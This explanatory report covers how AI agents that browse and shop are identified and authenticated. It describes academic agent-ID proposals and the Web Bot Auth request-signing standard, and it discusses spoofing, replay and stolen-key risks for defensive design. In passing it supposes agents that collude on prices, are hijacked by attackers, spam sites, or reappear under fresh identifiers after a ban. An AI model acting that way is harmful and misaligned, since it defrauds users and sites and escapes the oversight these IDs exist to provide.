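# Identity and authentication protocols for AI agents: what they prove and whom they hold to account

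## AI agents on the web and the parties behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, towards a goal someone has set. Identity and authentication protocols for AI agents are technical rules that let an agent show other computers where it comes from and, in some versions, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. For most of the web's history, a shop could assume that a person had placed each order, while automated programs, or bots, mostly collected pages for search engines. Shops can no longer assume this, because consumer agents now buy things too. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (Mithun MK, 2026) describes products such as OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark that read their users' email and shop for them. Bots of all kinds now send more than half the traffic that reaches sites on Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure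 company, according to its report *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

### Who takes part in a purchase

Suppose Ana tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120. Ana is the user, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the agent as a service is the operator (some academic papers say "deployer"). The online shop is the site, which receives the agent's requests.

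Engineers do not all use these words in the same way. Cloudflare's usage is close to the one here. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes its definition of personal agents as automations, usually run by an operator, that take instructions from a human and pursue a goal "by controlling a cloud computer or browser". Cloudflare's two examples are Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI. But *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, uses "agent" for the program that sends the web requests, which can be an ordinary browser under automatic control, with no AI in it. Its "user" can be a person or another system, so under the draft's definitions Ana's AI agent could itself count as the user of the browser it controls.

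An agent differs from an older bot in whom it works for. Lee, in *The age of agents*, contrasts GPTBot, a crawler (a program that fetches pages in bulk) that does one repetitive job for its owner, OpenAI, with an agent that works for the person who asked it to book a flight. Between these cases, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists bots that act for a group of users, for a corporation or government, or for several constituencies at once, and it calls "bot vs. human" a probably unhelpful binary. The difference matters to a shop, which may want to turn away a competitor's price scraper and welcome a customer's agent, even though both fetch the same product pages.

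Ana's agent reaches the shop through a subagent, a second agent that it starts for the narrower task of comparing prices and filling the basket. The subagent uses a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers and takes commands from software. Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Cloudflare offer this service. As Lee points out, these firms' customers use the browsers, and not necessarily the firms themselves, so the shop learns little about who is directing a request from the browser company's name on it. The shop uses a content delivery network, a group of servers that answers requests for the site and filters out unwanted traffic before it reaches the shop's own machines. When the subagent pays, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the payment request between the shop's bank and the bank that issued Ana's card.

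Each of these parties holds a different piece of the story:

| Party | Part in Ana's purchase | What it knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (user) | Sets the goal and the limit | What she meant |
| Operator | Runs the agent and the subagent | Ana's account, her instruction, the agents' steps |
| Remote browser company | Runs the browser | Its customer, the pages the browser opened |
| Content delivery network | Screens requests for the shop | The request, and traffic to its other client sites |
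| Shop (site) | Sells the shoes | The request, the order, the delivery address |
| Card network and banks | Move the money | The card, the shop, the amount |

Only Ana and the operator know about the $120. Some agents involve fewer parties. OpenClaw, for example, can run on the user's own computer, and its requests then leave through the same internet connection as her browsing.

### What the shop receives

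A web request is a short message that names the page wanted and includes lines of extra information called headers. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied logs from 36 websites at their university. The logs had typical fields for each request: a line of text describing the visitor's software, the time, the visitor's network address (which the researchers scrambled for privacy), the organisation that controls the address, the site and page, the outcome, the amount of data sent, and the page the visitor came from. None of these fields names a person. In Ana's case, the shop would find the name of a common browser, an address that belongs to a cloud provider, and a series of shoe pages.

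Logging in identifies an account but does little to show who is using it, because an agent with a user's password logs in exactly as the user would.

Bryan Becker argues in Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that the root of the problem is that the site deals with an intermediary and loses its direct view of the user. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's traffic through another company's servers, have hidden visitors for years, but a site that disliked them could block them and ask people to switch them off. According to Rijo, Cloudflare expects blocking to fail once most traffic comes from agents, because the site would be turning away most of its customers. Cloudflare sells tools for sorting this traffic, and its post gives neither the current share of agent traffic nor a date by which agents will account for most of it. The shop's difficulty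 with Ana's order does not depend on this forecast, because a single order from an unknown cloud address is enough to cause it.

### Why the older means of identification fail

The user-agent string is the line of text describing the visitor's software. The name is older than AI agents and refers to any program, such as a browser, that acts for a user. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard for crawlers by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, lets crawlers set their own names and recommends including them in this string, as in "ExampleBot/0.1" for a crawler called ExampleBot. Nobody checks the string, so anyone can copy it, and Nottingham describes these strings as "trivially spoofed". An impostor can get in under a respected name, and the bot that really bears the name may then be blocked for what the impostor did. Meunier and Major also note that an agent driving Chromium, the open-source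 browser underneath Google Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even when it is also meant to tell the site that it is something else.

Sites therefore rely more on IP addresses, the numbers that tell the network where to send a reply. These are harder to fake, but they identify a connection and reveal little about who is using it. Ana's subagent reaches the shop from an address that the browser company rents from a cloud provider and may use for many customers. If the shop blocks the address after one of them misbehaves, it blocks Ana too, possibly permanently. Nottingham observes that people blocked this way get no explanation and have little recourse. A determined abuser, however, can switch addresses through a VPN. Operators of honest bots also lose the reputation attached to their old addresses when they move to another cloud provider. They could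 buy their own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe that as expensive and slow, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

A third method is the shared secret, a password or access key that the program presents with each request. It works well between two companies that already have a contract. But Ana's agent may visit a shop that its operator has never heard of, and the operator cannot agree on a separate secret with every shop on the web, or replace them all after a leak. A shared secret also cannot prove to a third party which side produced a message, because both sides hold it. This second problem matters more once money is involved. If the operator denies sending an order, the shop cannot use the secret to prove otherwise, since the shop could have made the record itself. Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets in their protocol partly for this reason.

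Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994, to list which bots may fetch which pages. The file relies on the names that bots give themselves, so it doesn't establish who they are, and it has no means of enforcing the owner's rules. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization."

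Kim and colleagues measured how well bots comply with robots.txt, following 130 self-declared bots over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each, and on other sites they recorded how often bots fetched it. Compliance fell as the rules tightened. Bots that gather data for search-engine marketing complied best, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The researchers also traced some violations attributed to otherwise compliant bots to impostors using their names. Because the study identified bots by their declared names, impostors could have affected its other results too. All its sites also belonged to one university. A smaller study they cite was more favorable to AI companies, finding that six of seven AI bots promised to respect robots.txt and did. Both results fit the view that many bots comply but that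 a site cannot use the file to stop those that don't.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out machines, do not meet this need. AI now solves them easily, as Kim and colleagues note. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not help the shop, because it would block Ana's agent when the shop wants to sell her the shoes.

### Public-key signatures

The newer protocols build on digital signatures, which don't require a shared secret. The operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, the operator's software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, a short code sent with the message. The shop then uses the public key to check the signature against the message. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character in the signed part of the message.

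Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so the shop can check signatures but cannot make them. This removes the ambiguity about who wrote the order. The two companies don't need any prior contact, because the operator can put its public key at a web address it controls, where any shop can fetch it. Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing bots' web requests that engineers are now standardising at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses this arrangement.

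A valid signature proves only that someone who held the private key signed the message. A thief with a copy of the key can sign just as well, and an eavesdropper can resend an old signed message unless it carries an expiry date or some other mark that the site checks. A swindler can also generate keys, publish them and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major state that, in their own protocol, a site cannot tell from a valid signature which company runs the agent, whether the agent is malicious, or whether anyone gave permission for the request.

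Several industries are building on this base. Cloudflare and Google engineers are writing the signing standard, and an IETF working group adopted their draft in September 2026. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon signs traffic from the browsers it hosts for agents, that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and that the web companies Vercel and Shopify have added support. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare on schemes for purchases by agents. In August 2026, Cloudflare also announced its own payment wallets and an optional identity for agents (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Academic researchers have mostly worked on a broader idea, the agent ID, which identifies an agent or one run of it and comes with information that others can look up.

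### The questions behind one pair of shoes

Suppose the subagent finds a pair for $112. Delivery adds $14, the shop charges Ana's card $126, and Ana tells her bank that she never agreed to the charge. The shop, the bank and perhaps eventually a court will want to know different things. The following sections explain the concepts behind their questions one at a time.

- Which operator runs the agent? The shop needs this before the sale, to decide whether to serve the request at all, and after it, to know whom to call. Authentication and approval both bear on it.
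- Which instance was it? An instance is one particular run of an agent, such as a single session. An operator may have thousands going at once, and a shop that catches one misbehaving would rather stop that one than all of them. Proposals for agent IDs try to make this possible.
- For whom did it act? The shop may want to recognise a returning customer, or refuse one it has banned. Ana may prefer that it learn no more than it must.
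- With what authority? The bank will ask whether Ana allowed this purchase, whether her $120 included delivery, and whether her agent could hand the job to a subagent. These are matters of delegation and consent.
- What did the agent do? Someone has to have kept a record of the pages, the basket and the price at checkout, and the institution that needs the record has to be able to get it. That is the problem of visibility.
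- Who answers for it? Somebody must explain the extra $6 and may have to bear it: Ana, the operator, the shop or the bank. This is accountability.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An earlier version of Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) describes a case much like Ana's, in which Alice's agent fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs the request, the browser signs it again, and the receiving site can verify both signatures. They show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice wanted. This gap is deliberate, as the charter for the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group covers authenticating the agent and places authenticating the person who uses it out of scope.

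## What an agent ID should identify: the academic proposals

Suppose Ana's subagent malfunctions and starts adding the same shoes to the basket and removing them, hundreds of times a minute. The shop can at best use the signature to identify the company that published the key. To stop this session and keep serving the operator's others, the shop needs an identifier for the session itself. Since 2024, researchers have been working out what this identifier, the agent ID, should look like and what information should come with it.

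### Four things an ID could name

An agent ID could identify the operator, the product, the model version or the instance. The product is the agent as the operator sells it, including its instructions, its tools and the underlying model. The model version is a particular set of weights, the numbers that a developer fixes in training and that determine how the model responds. The instance is a single session, such as the one in which Ana asked for shoes.

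*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of three papers led by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, leaves open what an agent ID should identify. An identifier could show only that some AI agent took part in an exchange, or it could name one agent uniquely. It could be a header in a web request or a watermark in a picture, and Chan and colleagues suggest attaching it mainly to acts that matter, such as purchases. They pair identifiers with real-time monitoring, which lets someone step in while an agent is misbehaving, and activity logs, which investigators can read afterwards. Unique names make both more useful. For example, several agents whose prices move together may be colluding, but monitoring can reveal this only if the agents can be told apart.

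The follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), settles on the instance as what an ID should identify. It compares an agent ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. Chan and colleagues want an ID this specific because two sessions of the same product can behave very differently, since their users give them different instructions and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. A user account distinguishes Ana's sessions from other people's but not from each other.

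Chan and colleagues define an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, which is usually a chat session. Software is easy to copy, so the definition has to cover conversations that split. If Ana asks for a second answer to the same question and continues from both answers, she has created two instances, because the two conversations no longer affect each other. If she closes a session and reopens it later, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old ID, because anything that went wrong earlier is still relevant.

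The proposed identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. A "system" here is a model plus the software around it, so the first part combines the product and the model version. ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have a different system identifier from ChatGPT running on the older GPT-3.5. The operator's name would go in the information attached to the identifier.

### What the ID carries and who may read it

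In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues call the attached information an agent card. The card for Ana's subagent would list the system's test results and past incidents, the subagent's tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it. The card could also name Ana, the model's developer and the company that supplies the computing power. The paper also suggests recording both the goal the user gave the agent and the goal the system appears to be pursuing, but doesn't specify who would judge the second or how.

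In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose that operators start with a shorter list: a system card (a developer's published description of a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. They would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for instance when a company connects an agent to critical infrastructure.

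The shop, Ana and any other agent in the exchange would receive the ID directly, while auditors and regulators could get it from records. Not all of them would see everything in it. An operator could show the shop the system card and reveal Ana's name only to authorities with a legal reason to ask. The paper acknowledges that this arrangement is fragile, because anyone who obtains a name can pass it on. The ID should also accompany the transaction, so a bank that makes a payment for an agent should show the agent's ID to whoever receives the money.

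In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent working across many services malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Without a common ID, each service can revoke the agent's access key, but the agent then moves on to the next service. If the agent has a common ID, the services can all report it to the operator, which then has good reason to inspect that session and shut it down. This works only if the operator responds, and the paper admits that it might not.

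### Three hard cases

The choice of name matters most when an agent changes, multiplies or shares parts with another.

In the first case, the operator replaces the model while Ana's subagent is still comparing prices. The operator and product names stay the same, so a shop that knows only those cannot detect the change. Under the scheme in *IDs for AI Systems*, the system half of the identifier should change. The instance half would presumably stay the same, since the user and the history are the same, although the paper does not discuss a mid-session switch. The shop would then need a link between the old and new identifiers, like the one Chan and colleagues recommend when a customer trains a model further, creating a new system. Even with the link, the subagent's good behaviour before the switch becomes weaker evidence of what it will do next.

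Suppose Ana's session starts three subagents, and the shop is selling a limited edition, one pair per customer. Each subagent has its own history, so each gets its own ID, and the shop sees three customers unless the IDs refer back to the session that started the subagents. An operator can record these links when it runs all the agents itself. This is harder when the agents are spread over several companies, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a subagent. Users can also deliberately break the links by copying the contents of one session into a new one by hand.

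In the third case, two operators run the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. One operator has its agent ask the user before every purchase and the other does not. An ID that named only the model would be the same for both agents, so the careful operator would share the blame for the careless one's mistakes. But if the model itself has a flaw, such as a vulnerability to a certain kind of attack, a site will want to know about every agent built on that model, whoever runs it.

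| What the ID names | The model changes in mid-task | One session starts three subagents | Two operators run the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Same name | One name for all four, if one company runs them | Two names |
| Product | Same name | One name for all four, if they are the same product | Two names |
| Model version | New name | One name for all four, if they use the same model | One name |
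| Instance | Same name, but the record should show the change | Four names, which need links | A separate name for every session |

No single row is enough for the shop, which needs the operator's name to know whom to call, the model version to know which weaknesses to expect, and the instance to block one session without blocking the others. This favours an ID that names the instance and attaches the other details, which is roughly the design the academic proposals have converged on.

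### Linking acts on different sites

The third paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), puts more weight on linking agents to their actions and subagents. It compares the agent ID with OAuth tokens, which online services issue to software acting for a user. A token is specific to one service, so it cannot show that the agent causing trouble at the shoe shop is the one that caused trouble at an airline an hour earlier. It also cannot connect a subagent to the agent that created it. An ID that the agent presents to every service could do both.

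In this paper, the ID also holds two other kinds of evidence, identity binding and certification. Identity binding verifies the legal identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there is a legal need. Certification attaches checkable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval.

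Similar certificates for websites have a poor record. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, sold privacy seals to websites and often failed to do the checks it claimed to do. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The sites with the most to hide may have been the most eager to buy one. A shop that prefers agents with many certificates could likewise end up favoring less trustworthy agents.

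Police could follow links between IDs too. *IDs for AI Systems* gives a hypothetical example in which a user's agent starts subagents at several operators and has each one make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the record of the call, and investigators follow the IDs back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues caution that police could often trace such calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs might only save time, and that a scammer could choose operators that don't issue them.

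### How much a valid ID would prove

According to Chan and colleagues, the shop can rely on an ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, the party named as its author wrote it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the shop trusts the author.

Existing technology handles the first two fairly well. Encrypted connections prevent tampering in transit, and a digital signature shows that the holder of the author's key issued the ID. For the third, the paper suggests adapting standards that bind a record of origin to content such as a photograph, so that an ID would be tied to particular outputs.

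When an operator signs a statement that a request comes from session 7, the shop learns only that the operator vouches for this. The shop cannot look inside the operator's computers to check that session 7 sent the request, or that yesterday's session 7 was the same one, and better cryptography does not solve this problem. An instance ID is therefore only as reliable as the operator's record-keeping, and an operator with something to hide could give a misbehaving session a fresh ID. The paper sets aside the fourth condition, trust in the author, as a social question, but much of the scheme's value depends on it.

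A valid ID can also carry wrong information. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to that card would have passed every check and still described an older model. The researchers also worry that if sites come to depend on IDs and an attacker's agent uses someone else's, an innocent user may be falsely accused and lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as the only evidence.

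### IDs without an operator

All of this assumes an operator that can issue the ID. Ana could instead run OpenClaw on her own computer, and *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the practical details of that case to future work. Decentralised identifiers are one possible answer, because no company has to issue them. Software on Ana's computer generates a pair of keys, derives the identifier from the public key and publishes a short document that lists the key. A site can then ask for proof by sending a random message, which the agent signs with the private key.

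Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, build a full scheme on such identifiers. They argue that a central registrar suits agents badly because people copy and retire agents quickly, on platforms that don't trust one another. By their account, two earlier designs rely more on other parties' opinions: the LOKA Protocol uses reputation scores and votes, and a framework by Huang and colleagues has trusted issuers vouch for what an agent can do. Their own scheme supplements the keys with a fingerprint of the model, measurements of the agent's behaviour, and a record of the human owner and what that owner has allowed.

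The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if the weights change. Ramil and colleagues call it a "partial identifier" because every agent built on the same release shares it. Like the model version in the example of the two operators above, it cannot be used alone to distinguish those agents.

The scheme makes a more ambitious attempt to detect a changed model, which is hard to do. The registry stores the hash that the owner registered, but the owner keeps the weights secret, so a site cannot recompute the hash from the running model. The scheme instead monitors behaviour for changes such as slower answers or more frequent refusals. In the paper's example, a trading agent's 95th-percentile response time, the time within which it gives 95 percent of its answers, has a baseline of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. An alarm goes off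 when the figure differs from the baseline by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a reading of 280 sets it off.

Ramil and colleagues prove that the scheme detects model swaps, but only those that push at least one monitored measurement past its limit, which is nearly the definition of the alarm. They defend the theorem as conditional and acknowledge that a careful enough swap escapes it and that a slow network can cause a false alarm. So a site still has no certain way to confirm which model it is dealing with.

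A decentralised identifier identifies whoever holds its key, so what it refers to depends on how the operator assigns keys. It identifies a whole product if the operator uses one key for that product, or a single session if the operator makes a new key each time. Because anyone can make keys for free, a banned agent can return the next day under a new identifier. The scheme charges a fee for registering on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. This would make it expensive to create thousands of agents but would hardly stop someone who needs only one new identifier. If the owner uses a pseudonym, the scheme can show which owner is responsible but cannot make that owner pay more than the money locked in beforehand.

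### Who would adopt agent IDs

An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues contrast IDs with tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions, which help a user immediately even if nobody else has them. An operator that issued IDs today would bear the cost at once but gain little until sites began to request them.

The three papers led by Chan therefore look to the parties that agents depend on to encourage the use of IDs. Banks could demand an ID before a large transfer, and governments could require banks to do so. Sites could limit the number of requests from each agent without an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments in areas such as payments and contact with people, while still letting agents without IDs use the services. Keeping access open seems wise for a shop, because it loses a sale whenever it turns Ana's agent away.

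Sites would struggle to enforce a stricter rule. Ordinary programs have no agent IDs, so a site that serves both would first have to work out which visitors are agents, and an agent that clicks through the pages as a person would can avoid being asked for an ID. Strict enforcement could also harm users. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services admit only agents from certified operators, users will have to choose among those operators, even if their logging is intrusive. They suggest a free, automated source of identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues security certificates to websites.

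Early mistakes in ID systems could last a long time. Large companies might build systems that refuse to recognise their rivals' IDs, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. Chan and colleagues also point to the Border Gateway Protocol. Networks use it to tell one another where to send traffic, but it does not verify what they claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have since been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol.

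### How far anyone has tested them

These four papers offer scenarios and definitions, and Ramil and colleagues add proofs and a worked example, but none of the papers reports a trial. The evidence that agent IDs would help is therefore still mostly argument by analogy with aircraft, cars and websites.

An international panel of experts reached a similar view in November 2025, in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The panel reviewed verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for single instances, and systems that record what users permit. It judged all of these to be at an early stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale. The unsolved problems included cost, fit with existing systems, and resistance to tampering. The full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*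 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed three months later.

Standards bodies have also taken up agent identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites two documents from a Chinese national standards committee, one on identity codes for agents and one on managing their identities. Signed web requests are further along in practice, since Amazon and OpenAI already send them, but they identify a key rather than a session.

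## Authentication: signing an agent's web requests

Authentication means checking that a request comes from the party it names. A shop authenticates a customer by checking their password. With Web Bot Auth, a site can authenticate automated software by checking the signature on each request against the operator's published key.

Meunier and Major mainly want the protocol to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before. Tying that party to a domain name is optional. Today a site owner who wants to know what a bot has been doing searches the logs for an IP address or a user-agent string. With Web Bot Auth, the owner would search for a web address that the site's software has verified. The signature does not depend on the IP address, so an operator keeps its record when it moves to another cloud provider.

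The scheme is a set of rules on top of HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from 2024 for signing parts of a web request. (HTTP is the protocol that browsers and sites use to exchange requests and pages.)

### One signed request

Suppose Ana's operator controls the domain operator.example, the shop is at shoes.example, and at 10:00 Ana's subagent requests a page about a running shoe. For now, assume the subagent contacts the shop directly rather than through a remote browser.

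The request carries three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with some details about the signature. The third header, Signature, holds the signature itself.

| Field | Value in Ana's request | What the shop uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | shoes.example | Checking that the signer meant the request for this site |
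| signature-agent | The address of operator.example | Finding the public keys |
| created | 10:00:00 | Checking when the signature's validity starts |
| expires | 10:05:00 | Refusing the request after this time |
| keyid | A hash of the public key | Picking the right key from the operator's list |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Ignoring signatures made for other purposes |
| nonce (optional) | A long random string | Spotting a second use of the same signature |

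The operator's software writes these values as a few lines of text in a fixed format, called the signature base, and signs that text. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it received, and the check fails if the two versions differ.

A signature need only cover the Signature-Agent entry and either the site's name or the full address of the page. If it covers only the site's name, it is valid for any request to that shop until it expires. Someone who captured the headers from Ana's request to look at a shoe could attach them to an order for ten pairs, and the signature would still pass. Meunier and Major therefore recommend also covering the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data, and the path, which identifies the page.

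Even then, the signature does not protect the body of the request, where submitted data such as the size, quantity and delivery address usually go. To protect the body, the operator's software has to add a header containing a hash of it and sign that header too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because software would have to hold each body in memory to compute the hash before sending it. That is sensible for crawlers, but in a purchase the body contains the order, and an operator that follows only the minimum rules leaves it unsigned.

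The operator also chooses the expiry time, within limits that each site can set. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for sites to publish prices and conditions for machine access, builds on Web Bot Auth and allows only five minutes.

### The shop's check

When the request arrives, the shop's software works through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers. It can reject the request if they are malformed, and it can ignore a signature that lacks the web-bot-auth tag.
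2. It looks for a stored key that belongs to operator.example and matches the keyid. If it finds one, it goes straight to step 4.
3. Otherwise it fetches the key directory, a file at a fixed location on operator.example that lists the operator's public keys. The connection must be encrypted, which shows that the file really came from that domain, and the shop must not follow a redirect to another address. The shop then picks the key whose hash matches the keyid.
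4. It rebuilds the signature base and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. It compares the created and expires times with its own clock and, if it has chosen to require nonces, checks that it has not seen this one before.

The request is verified if every check passes and invalid if the signature, the covered parts, the key or the times fail. It is unverified if the shop cannot get enough information to decide, for example because operator.example is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified request as one clue among others and to fall back on their existing methods for handling bots.

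Distinguishing between invalid and unverified protects operators from their own outages. If sites discarded their stored keys whenever they couldn't reach a directory, a short failure at operator.example would lock its agents out of those sites. So a site must keep its stored keys when a fetch fails. But if the directory loads and no longer lists a key, the site must stop using that key for the operator. The shop can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, since ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. It can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

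Sites have to store each key with the address it came from. Suppose a swindler publishes a key at swindler.example and sends the shop a harmless signed request, so the shop stores the key. The swindler then signs a second request with the same key but puts operator.example in the header. A shop that looked up keys by keyid alone would find the key, verify the signature and attribute the request to Ana's operator. The operator could not detect or prevent this, because the shop would never contact the operator's directory.

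At the working group's November 2025 meeting, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related danger that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Someone who copies the operator's public key still cannot sign with it. Under the September 2026 rules, they also cannot claim the operator's genuine requests as their own, because each signature must cover the address in its Signature-Agent entry. An operator can also prove that it holds the matching private keys by signing the directory with each of them.

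Fetching a directory is also risky because a stranger chooses the address that the shop's server will contact. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the shop's private network or of a file that never ends. Meunier and Major tell sites to block private addresses and to limit the file's size, the number of keys and the waiting time.

The checks take little time. Chowdhury built a working version of the terms.txt exchange, which checks prices and permissions as well as signatures, and found that it added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request on one virtual processor. An attacker could still keep the processor busy by sending a flood of requests with invalid signatures, so Chowdhury recommends checking the expiry time and nonce before doing any cryptography.

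### Replay

In a replay, someone captures a genuine signature and reuses it. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders on the network, but any company that decrypts the request along the way, including the shop's content delivery network, can read them. A captured signature works only until it expires, and only for requests that match the parts it covers.

With a nonce, the shop can refuse even an exact copy of a request. It records each nonce it accepts and rejects any later request that carries it. This is difficult for a large site, because all its servers have to share one record and check and update it in a single step. For example, an early version of Chowdhury's software accepted two identical requests if they arrived together while it was still fetching the operator's key. The corrected version reserves the nonce before it fetches anything.

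The June 2026 draft by Meunier and Major recommended nonces and suggested 64 random bytes. Their September version adds no nonce rules and refers readers to the general standard, so each site decides whether to require them. Without nonces, someone could repeat a request until its signature expires. Repeating a request for a shoe page does little harm, but a repeated order could charge Ana twice unless the shop catches duplicates some other way.

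An operator could save computing time and some data by making one signature and attaching it to thousands of requests, but anyone who saw that signature could then use it like a stolen password. Meunier and Major forbid sites to treat such a signature as a long-lived pass. The sample signatures in their draft remain valid for about a hundred years so that programmers can keep testing software against them, and they warn readers not to copy this.

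A site can save effort more safely by verifying one signature and then issuing a cookie, a small piece of data that the agent's software sends back with each later request. A thief can steal a cookie too, so Meunier and Major say the cookie should expire no later than the signature and allow no more than the signature did.

### Stolen keys

Operators replace their keys from time to time, which is called rotation. The operator adds the new key to its directory, keeps the old one there until it expires, and then removes it. The sample key in the draft lasts 30 days. Sites recognise the operator by the address of its directory, so the operator keeps its reputation when its keys change.

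Rotation works less well in an emergency. Suppose a thief copies the operator's private key on Monday morning. The thief can now sign orders with current times and fresh nonces, and every shop will verify them as the operator's. At noon the operator discovers the theft and removes the key from its directory. But the sample directory in the draft lets sites keep their copy for 24 hours, so a shop that fetched it at 11:00 that morning could accept the thief's orders until 11:00 on Tuesday.

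The protocol has no way to revoke a key, meaning to tell every site at once to stop accepting it. In June, Meunier and Major asked operators to notify affected sites if possible. The September version calls removing the key from the directory the only remedy and says that only short signature lifetimes act faster. Short lifetimes help against someone who has captured a signature but do little against a thief who has the key and can make new signatures. The operator could instead tell sites to refresh their copies of the directory every hour, but sites would then have to fetch it more often and would have less protection if it went offline.

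If Ana disputes one of these orders, the operator can answer that a thief sent it, and the signature cannot show whether that is true. It does rule out the shop as the forger, which a shared password could not do. But anyone who had access to the key could have signed the order, including the operator's own staff. Meunier and Major recommend using a separate key for each agent or purpose, so that a theft from one product does not expose the others.

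An attacker might one day be able to work out the private key from the public one instead of stealing it, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and Ed25519, the two signature methods used in the draft's examples. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised moving without delay to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand such computers. Prodromou (2026), in *Upgrading Fediverse Cryptography*, discusses the advice for a network of independent social media servers that also sign their requests to one another. An operator using Web Bot Auth can switch only to an algorithm on the standard's public register, and the switch is useful only once sites can check the new signatures.

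### Proxies and remote browsers

The shop's content delivery network can pass the headers on unchanged for the shop to verify, or verify them itself and send the shop the result. The second arrangement saves the shop work, and the network can use the same stored keys for many client sites. But the shop then has to trust the network's result, and will need the original headers to prove anything later. If the network changes a signed part of the request, such as the path, the shop's own check will fail.

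This relay of machines is also why the signature is inside the request. At the November 2025 meeting, Brian Campbell suggested a less demanding method, mutual TLS, in which both computers prove their identities when they open an encrypted connection. That proof covers only one connection, and where a content delivery network sits in front of the shop, the agent's connection ends at the network. A signature in the headers can be passed on to the shop.

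A remote browser adds a second signer. In Meunier and Major's example of Alice, her agent signs the method, site name and path of a request, together with its own Signature-Agent entry. One second later the remote browser signs the same parts of the request, its own entry, and the headers that make up the agent's signature. The site looks up two directories and checks each signature separately. (The example omits the expiry times that the draft requires elsewhere.)

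The September version, unlike the June one, requires a browser that signs the agent's signature to also sign every part of the request that the agent signed. If the browser signed only the agent's signature headers and not the path, someone could move all the headers to a request for a different page, and the browser's signature would still pass. A browser that has altered any part the agent signed must not sign the agent's signature.

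Even if both checks succeed, the site doesn't know why the browser company forwarded the agent's request. The headers would look the same whether Alice's operator hired the browser company or someone at that company found the signed request in a log and sent it on before it expired. The June draft warns that multiple signatures do "not, by itself, express authorization, delegation, or consent", and the September draft keeps the warning. A site that wants to know these things needs a separately signed statement or its own agreement with the companies involved.

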